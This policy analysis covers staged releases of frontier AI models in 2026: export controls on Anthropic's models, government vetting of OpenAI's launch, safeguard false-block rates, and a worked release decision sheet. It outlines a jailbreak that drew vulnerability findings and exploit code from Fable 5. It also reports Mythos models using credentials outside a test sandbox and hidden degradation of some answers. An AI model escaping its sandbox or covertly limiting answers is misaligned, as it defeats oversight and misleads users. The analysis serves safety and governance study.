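Reports differ on how long the restriction on Anthropic lasted because they measure different periods. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, counts 18 days from the first letter to its withdrawal. Fable 5's customers waited 19 days, until 1 July. Fortune (2026) rounded the period to two weeks. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the letter of 26 June came one week after the first, but it came two weeks after.

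Accounts also differ on whether the controls ended completely. S&P Global (2026) described a partial reversal, whereas Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. They probably differ because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its wider group of partners, including those abroad. Lifting the licence requirement did not restore the access that every user had on 9 June.

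### How export law reached Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everyone.

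Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to semiconductor makers. According to Mayer Brown, he relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

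It was doubtful that either power applied here. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software differently. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepted that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to overturn the directive.

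Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology, and whether it had held other companies' models to the same standard (Members of Congress, 2026). According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

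### The evidence about the jailbreak

The directive followed a report from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

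Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from public models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but according to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

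The government has published much less. Kessler, asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, replied that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body within the Commerce Department, does this kind of assessment. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

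Those two accounts are hard to reconcile. CAISI's reported view does not prove that the directive was a mistake, because even strong safeguards can be too weak for a very dangerous model. The government may also have had secret information about who was trying to misuse the model. But it has not shown that Fable 5 posed a greater danger on 12 June than the models it left alone.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the technique Amazon had reported. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

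Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June covered only Mythos 5. The letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could name its users. Trusted-partner programmes usually limit access to known users in this way, but here the Commerce Secretary controlled the list and could change it at any time.

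In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The restriction ended after the repair and the commitments, but outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough.

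### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its release. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

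Officials cited no law that obliged OpenAI to agree. The closest basis for the request was the June order, which provides for joint selection of partners, but the framework for carrying out that provision did not exist yet. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. It was legally free to refuse, but it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it, since the Commerce Department had shut a rival out of the market less than two weeks earlier. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit models if they did not follow the order's path.

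Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not government approval of each customer. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave officials customers' names and they responded with feedback. OpenAI put it more mildly in its announcement, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It did not disclose whether officials had rejected anyone, so it's unclear how much the approvals changed the list.

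CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. CAISI's test results have not been made public, unlike those in OpenAI's system cards, so outsiders can judge some of the evidence for the launch but not the evidence that satisfied the government.

The two sides also gave different accounts of how the episode ended. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the company alone decided when and how widely to release its models. The law did not require permission, but Axios' source said in June that Lutnick had wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and OpenAI announced the launch only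 after further tests and meetings. A company planning for this kind of request should assume it must satisfy the government before widening access, even if officials say no permission is required.

### The August framework and what followed

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and two days later the White House announced that the framework was complete. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics were also undisclosed (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

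The public therefore knows little beyond the outline in the June order. In August, for instance, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies to test Astra, but outsiders could not check whether such a test followed the framework or whether the framework set a standard Astra had to meet.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large developers had read the rules, while developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. A small developer that has not seen the rules does not know which abilities the government will test, so it may have to delay a launch for a review that a larger rival prepared for months earlier. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the rules to be published.

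In the autumn the administration turned towards what Trump called "self-policing". On 29 September he and six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it, the companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
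- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- a board committee that reviews the audits

These layers could affect a staged release, although none of them determines who gets a model first. For example, an auditor might find that a company had widened access before its monitoring was ready.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that a public promise may still have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke it. It also criticises the accord for not settling when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene, questions that the June restrictions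 had raised.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date. The Super Intelligence Force, a new interagency body, has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, or until 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

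### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's arrangements with developers predate the June order. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on testing models and reducing their risks. The agreements are voluntary and do not let the government veto a launch. In May 2026 CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said expanded agreements with industry would help the centre do more of this work, according to SEN-X (2026), an AI news digest.

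These tests usually happen before release, while the company can still change the model or its safeguards. The government learns about new abilities, and the developer gets a second opinion from people who may know more about certain threats. The order's framework is similar but focuses on hacking and gives the NSA the central role. CAISI's parent institute has only a consulting role under the order, but CAISI tested both companies' models in June and July.

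After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic promised the government more than the older agreements had required. Officials will be able to test the safeguards as well as the model, and Anthropic will assign staff to work with them. The company will also notify the government of serious jailbreaks, contribute computing power and take part in the clearinghouse. These additions respond to the June dispute, which was about how well the safeguards worked rather than what the model could do without them.

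It's doubtful whether CAISI can handle this workload. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and it had no permanent director. Its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

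Some people quoted by AP feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but if the centre's tests can help end a restriction on a product worth billions of dollars, customers and competitors need a way to know that the results did not depend on a company's standing with the administration. Publishing at least a summary of each test would give them one.

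### Does a limited preview count as deployment in law?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law governing AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. Legal duties at release come mainly from US states and the European Union, and each law sets its own conditions for when its duties apply.

The EU AI Act attaches most duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. There is no minimum number of customers, so a preview that gave one European bank free access for its own security work would normally count, while a preview confined to American organisations would not. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but this exemption applies much more clearly to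 an outside evaluator than to a bank scanning its own systems. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before the model reaches the market.

OpenAI's preview shows how the trigger can come before general availability. On 7 July, when the company announced the launch, it also said it was expanding preview access globally. If that expansion admitted a previously ineligible organisation in the EU, GPT-5.6 reached the EU market then rather than on 9 July.

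California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to CAISI or a red-teaming firm is therefore not deployment, but giving it to a company that will use it to find flaws in its own products almost certainly is. OpenAI would have had a weak case for calling its preview an evaluation. It wanted to test the safeguards, but the partners were customers doing their own work.

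Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI published the system card for its preview on time. Unlike Anthropic's policy, SB 53's definition of deployment has no exemption for models released only to partners, so Anthropic probably had to publish something about Mythos Preview regardless of its own policy.

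New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the previews of 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for activities such as training and evaluation. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, so a preview for partners' own work will probably count as deployment in New York too.

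None of these laws requires government approval for a release, and they do little to regulate the later stages of a staged release. SB 53 requires another transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so giving 10,000 more users access to the same model does not trigger one, and OpenAI's framework has the same gap.

### Who should be able to stop a release?

The administration's case rests on what the models can do and how quickly harm could follow. The government has intelligence about foreign hackers that no company has, and it can compare models from several developers. If a jailbreak exposes dangerous abilities, attackers can collect exploits every day the model stays public. Nobody can take those exploits back, but a suspended model can return within weeks. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had not responded seriously to the warning. The White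 House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues for addressing such dangers in partnership with industry and without burdensome rules.

This is a good argument for being able to suspend a model quickly on incomplete evidence. It is less convincing as a defence of the Fable 5 directive, which lasted well over two weeks and took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it. A suspension limited to a few days, which the government could extend only by producing evidence, would keep most of the protection.

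OpenAI objected to making customer-by-customer approval the default, saying it "keeps the best tools" from people who need them, including defenders and partners abroad. The process also scales badly. If officials could clear 20 customers a week, they would need almost five years to clear 5,000, and OpenAI was already admitting thousands of security professionals through its own verification programme. Officials would also know less than OpenAI about how most of those customers use its models.

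The objection is weaker for the most dangerous tiers, such as Anthropic's Specialized Access, where the government already helps to review applicants. Because these tiers have so few users to check, officials can contribute information about foreign ownership or espionage that a company would struggle to find. The government could sensibly help to vet these few high-risk users, while published criteria decide access for larger groups.

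Other critics worry more about arbitrary power than about delay. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", Roytburg and Nolan reported, and the former Trump adviser Dean Ball said that the country had had an informal licensing system without consistent rules since Mythos. Without published criteria or an appeal process, a company cannot show that officials treated it worse than a competitor. Unfair treatment was plausible in Anthropic's case, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The government's later request to OpenAI makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic fully explains its actions, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

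Keeping the test itself secret is defensible, because developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help attackers. This does not justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for a restriction or the way to challenge one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control that lists the technical features that worry it and applies to every developer.

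Anthropic has proposed another way to make decisions more predictable. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On 12 June, the scale would have given both sides of the dispute specific criteria to argue about. But it supports Anthropic's side, because the Amazon technique would score low on the first point if weaker models could do the same work. A government should therefore want independent experts to help write the scale before relying on it.

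Anthropic also wants a statute that gives the government binding power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. A voluntary system, by contrast, fails as soon as one developer declines to take part. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, and Kessler pointed to export controls.

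His answer undermines the claim that a statute would replace a voluntary system with a compulsory one, because the government has already used compulsion. A statute could limit that power as well as confirm it. Opponents can reply that formal licensing would slow American companies without reaching the makers of downloadable models in China, and Kessler himself doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". These objections support a narrow power, such as one limited to models above a stated threshold, but they apply equally to the licence requirement that Lutnick imposed by letter.

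Congress may soon take this up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Incoming committee leaders had promised investigations but had not agreed on a bill, and some of them opposed a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

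## Deciding when to widen access

When a stage ends, a developer can open the same model to more people, open it with stronger safeguards, keep it restricted, or withdraw it. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after 13 days, kept GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. Anthropic offered the abilities of Mythos Preview to the public behind stronger safeguards, then spent five months adjusting how much those safeguards blocked.

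### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. When it restricted the model on 7 April 2026, it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". It released Fable 5 to the public 63 days later, on 9 June. Vetted users got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from calling existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version.

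The case for widening access depended on the safeguards, because the model itself had not become less dangerous in those 63 days. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks to win a bounty, and found no universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

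Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours of testing is only limited reassurance. If testers find them at a steady rate, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about one every 330 hours. A hundred equally skilled attackers could put in 330 hours in an afternoon. UK AISI had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window, so the most experienced outside testers had barely started when the company opened access to the model.

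Anthropic's April condition also covered only misuse by people. The company later tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so ordinary customers would see this behaviour much less often. Still, Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and classifiers that detect malicious requests are not designed to stop a model that oversteps during an innocent task.

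### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead of Fable. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, according to a company explanation quoted by Constellation Research.

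This arrangement is safe only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous work, so Anthropic has to choose the substitute separately for each field. By August it was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, which it judged less capable in biology than Fable 5. In November it was still sending flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 itself passes risky security requests to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

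Anthropic gave Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. It planned another version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry blocks removed and the cybersecurity blocks still on. Anthropic can therefore widen access in one field without widening it in the other.

Developers who use the API have to configure fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Without fallback, a block can make a task fail. In Anthropic's own tests on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In most other tests, an Opus model took over and the task could still earn credit.

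At launch, Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 by reducing the quality of its answers, without telling users, when they asked for help developing leading language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, it apologised and promised to make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026). Hidden limits are particularly harmful in a staged release because users cannot report a false block they don't know about, so the developer loses evidence it needs to correct its safeguards.

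### False blocks from June to November

Anthropic knew that Fable 5 would block too many requests. It had set the classifiers to catch even requests that were probably harmless, so that a harmful one would get through only if it looked very harmless. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

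| Date in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Change in what the public version blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | No public version |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions; nearly all biology blocked |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Mythos 5, for listed US organisations | New classifier blocks more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | Fable 5, updated | Mythos 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
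| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Some vulnerability discovery allowed |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing |

The July change came after export controls in June had led Anthropic to suspend both models. With the change, Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 partly by accepting more false blocks.

The launch figure of under 5% covers sessions of every kind, so it does not show which kinds were blocked most often. If one session in 50 concerned security and all of them triggered a fallback, they would add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that Fable 5 would not handle his routine work, such as investigating incidents and basic forensics, according to longform.social. General availability in June gave users like him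 little access to the new model's abilities in their own field.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch in biology, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports the 85% reduction and says that users should get far more help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists remained largely shut out.

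A developer can reduce false blocks by training a classifier that distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately, or by making the existing classifier less strict, which also lets more dangerous requests through. Anthropic said it had checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no figures for harmful requests missed before and after the update, so readers cannot tell how much of the 85% came from better classification.

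The November figures have the same gap. Help Net Security reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and that Anthropic considered the safeguards as robust as before. If those were the only two kinds of block, an overall fall of 55% means that roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. For every 100 of its blocks, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen from about 75 to 30 and biology blocks from about 25 to 15, leaving 45 in total.

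These numbers count correct blocks as well as false ones. TecAdmin (2026), a technology site, described the 55% as a reduction in blocks "on legitimate requests", whereas Help Net Security wrote only of fewer blocks. The difference matters because a classifier that stopped catching attackers would also produce fewer blocks. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 doesn't resolve which description is right. It says that many flagged queries go to weaker models but gives no rate.

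The public gained more from these updates than one would expect from the version numbers. If Fable 5.1 kept the August rate for biology, every 100 fallbacks at launch would have fallen to 15 in August and 9 in November, although Anthropic took the two measurements at different times and perhaps in different ways. Fable was already open to the public before the August update, so Anthropic widened access by blocking less, without admitting new users. Developers should make such changes as carefully as they add users.

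### Gemini 4 Argon opened after 13 days

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) have no entry for Argon on that date. They list its general availability on 13 October, along with Argon Cyber Permissive, a version for defensive security work available only to organisations on the Fairwind list.

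Google calls both versions "generally available". For the restricted one, this presumably means that approved customers can rely on it in production, since most customers cannot get it. A buyer who sees "GA" in a release note therefore still has to check whether access is limited to an allowlist.

The release notes give no reason for restricting access at first and no condition that Google had met by 13 October. The choice of security partners suggests that Google wanted defenders to have access first. Thirteen days is a short head start, about the average time maintainers took to patch a serious flaw found with Mythos Preview. It may have been enough if Argon found few flaws that existing models missed.

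Google and Anthropic both ended up giving the public a model with standard safeguards and vetted defenders a more permissive version. Google had done much the same with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on 16 September, and did so again in late November, when the notes mention a "Gemini 4 Neon for cyber". TecAdmin reported that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google calls its most capable reasoning model, also went to cyber defenders in late October before wider release on 10 November. A short preview for defenders is now almost routine at Google, which makes its timing easier to predict even without stated conditions.

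### Did any developer publish its conditions in advance?

None of the 2026 releases described so far came with a measurable condition for moving to the next stage. Anthropic came closest in April, when it said that wider access to Mythos-level abilities depended on better safeguards. This showed outsiders what kind of progress to look for, but Anthropic set no numerical threshold for "reliably prevent misuse". Only Anthropic could decide when the safeguards met that standard, and it decided they had before UK AISI finished testing.

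OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview without specifying a date or test result that would end it. It gave a rough schedule for expanding access to GPT-6 Cyber, but the schedule doesn't include conditions for stopping the expansion. OpenAI's framework also doesn't set a numerical threshold for adequate safeguards.

The most specific plan in the Fable 5 announcement concerned computing capacity. Anthropic included the model in its subscriptions until 22 June, planned to charge separately for it from 23 June, and promised to restore it to subscriptions once the company had enough capacity. Companies can evidently publish dates and conditions for a later stage when customers need them to budget.

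Even the thresholds in a safety framework can lack a numerical cutoff. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams attempt difficult biology projects with the model's help, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for new biological weapons. Zvi agreed with that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what higher score would have changed it.

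Developers have some reason to keep their limits private. An attacker who knows that a company tolerates a 1% failure rate can estimate how many times to try. A fixed list of conditions may also miss a danger that nobody foresaw, and a company that has met every published condition will find it awkward to hold back. Developers can easily solve the last problem by stating that the conditions are necessary for widening access but may not be sufficient.

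For sensitive limits, a developer could write the full conditions before the stage starts, give them to an outside auditor and publish a hash of the document, as Anthropic does with unpublished software flaws. It could release the document when the stage ends, so anyone could check that the developer hadn't changed the limits to fit the results. Limits on false blocks don't need to be secret, since attackers gain almost nothing from knowing them.

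### What the conditions should contain

When a developer sets a limit on jailbreaks, it should specify who attacks, for how long, and what counts as success. "Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed" means little if the attempts are old tricks from the internet. The attackers should be skilled people and automated systems that adapt to the safeguards, and the developer should keep the safeguards unchanged during the final round. It should also set a separate limit of zero for universal jailbreaks that can complete a realistic attack. The limit on ordinary jailbreaks has to be stricter before a public release than before an expansion to more verified defenders.

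The false-block limit should count interrupted tasks for each kind of user. Otherwise, a company could meet the limit by admitting millions of people who never ask about security. The limit should also count how many interrupted tasks a weaker model then completes, since getting a slightly worse assistant is a much smaller loss than getting no answer.

If the stage exists to give defenders time, the conditions for ending it should include the share of serious flaws for which users have had a patch for a set number of days. Any exceptions for infrastructure that is slow to update should be written down. Counting the flaws found would instead reward the developer for creating a backlog of unpatched ones.

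Somebody has to be responsible for the decision to widen access, so the document should name the people who must approve it. At least one of them should have no responsibility for sales. The document should also state what happens if they disagree, and who can restrict the model at any hour when there is no time to call a meeting.

Developers have said least about when to restrict access again. After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed starting preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its example was a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banks. A useful trigger would apply much earlier, when testers show that such an attack is possible. It should also specify the smallest restriction that would work, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

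### A worked decision sheet

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has given a model to 60 organisations for eight weeks and must decide whether to open it to the public. Its cybersecurity classifier has a loose setting and a strict one. Preview users work under the loose setting, while the strict one runs silently and records what it would have blocked. Red-teamers attack both. For rates measured by testing, the developer compares the limit with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, shown in brackets, so that a small test is unlikely to produce a pass by luck.

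| Condition, fixed before the preview | Limit | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that produce useful help with an attack | Under 1% | 48 of 3,000, or 1.6% (2.1%): fails | 12 of 3,000, or 0.4% (0.7%): passes |
| Universal jailbreaks found in the last 600 hours of expert testing | None | One: fails | None: passes |
| Legitimate tasks interrupted | Under 2% | 60 of 5,000, or 1.2% (1.5%): passes | 210 of 5,000, or 4.2% (4.8%): fails |
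| Runs in which the model attacks something outside its task | Under 0.1% | 0 of 4,000 (0.09%): passes | Same result |
| Serious flaws found in the preview that have had a patch for 14 days | At least 90% | 46 of 50, or 92%: passes | Same result |

The rest of the sheet covers people and reversals:

- The heads of safeguards and security must both sign, and the chief executive makes the final decision. If either head refuses, the model stays restricted for 14 days while an outside reviewer examines the evidence.
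- If anyone confirms a universal jailbreak that completes a realistic attack, the engineer on call sends all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model within an hour. Both heads must sign before the developer reverses this.
- If the model contributes to an attack on a real system, the developer suspends the accounts involved, applies the same restriction and informs the victim.
- If more than 6% of legitimate tasks are interrupted for seven days in a row, the head of safeguards must publish an explanation and a date for a repair.

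Neither setting passes every test, because the loose one lets through too many jailbreaks and the strict one blocks too much legitimate work. Without a rule for resolving this conflict, the approvers would have to choose after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching and a sales team waiting.

The developer wrote such a rule before the preview. Under it, nobody may waive the jailbreak limits, but the approvers may waive the false-block limit for 60 days if users can see every block and fewer than 2% of tasks remain unfinished after a weaker model has tried them. The developer gives the 210 interrupted tasks to its weaker model, which finishes 150. The other 60 are 1.2% of all tasks, with an upper limit of 1.5%, so the approvers may use the waiver.

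The approvers open the model to the public under the strict setting. The 60 preview organisations keep the loose setting, under the monitoring they already accepted. The waiver expires after 60 days. The public version then needs a new decision unless the developer has reduced the share of interrupted tasks to below 2%.

If the weaker model had finished only 40 of the tasks, 170 would have remained, or 3.4%. The model would then have stayed restricted even though it had passed every safety test. Some developers would find that too strict and could reasonably set a higher limit, but they should do so before the preview, because raising it after a model fails would defeat its purpose.

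The table can help keep approvers from widening access for a bad reason, but they also need to read the evidence from each of the 12 successful jailbreaks. If eleven produced scraps of public information and one produced a working exploit for a hospital system, the approvers should treat that one as a reason to wait, whatever the percentage.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of opening too soon

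Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". During such a delay, programmers, analysts and students go without a tool whose dangers lie mostly in fields unrelated to their work. Security defenders outside the preview lose more. According to Help Net Security, Mozilla found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its discovery of flaws compared with Mythos 5.1, so an organisation limited to the older version would miss flaws it could have fixed.

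A developer that widens access too soon can restrict it again, but it can't retrieve exploits that attackers have already obtained. It may also have to take the model away from customers who have built their work around it. This favours waiting when there is real doubt, because a company can end a delay at any time.

The comparison can be written down. Let *B* be the benefit of wider access per week, *L* the loss from a serious failure, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the chances of such a failure if the developer opens now or after *w* more weeks. Waiting is worthwhile if

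(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *w* × *B*.

Suppose that wider access is worth $20 million a week, a serious failure would cost $2 billion, and the developer is considering a four-week delay, which would cost $80 million. If the delay would cut the chance of failure from 5% to 3%, it would save an expected $40 million, so the developer should widen access now. Waiting would be the better choice if the delay would cut the chance from 5% to 0.5%, saving an expected $90 million.

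The case for a delay therefore depends on how much the risk will fall during it, not on how large the risk is. A developer would learn little about misuse from four more weeks with the same well-behaved partners, and *p*₂ might stay almost equal to *p*₁. Spending those weeks on expert attacks against the safeguards, or on patching, could reduce the expected loss a great deal. When the risk is high and the developer cannot lower it in the time available, the sensible choice is to keep the model restricted with no date for wider access, or to widen access to a version without the dangerous abilities.

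The formula does not show who benefits and who bears the losses. The developer collects much of *B* as revenue, while hospitals, banks and their customers would bear most of *L*. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will widen access too early, even if it estimates every probability honestly. This is the best reason to require approval from someone outside the business side and to let an outside reviewer see the numbers.

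Nobody can estimate the loss *L* well for biology, where a single failure might cause a catastrophe. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify waiting forever, so the formula stops being useful. Anthropic dealt with this by blocking nearly all biology at first and opening everything else. This gave other users early access while biologists had to wait, and in November those doing professional research still had to apply for an exemption.

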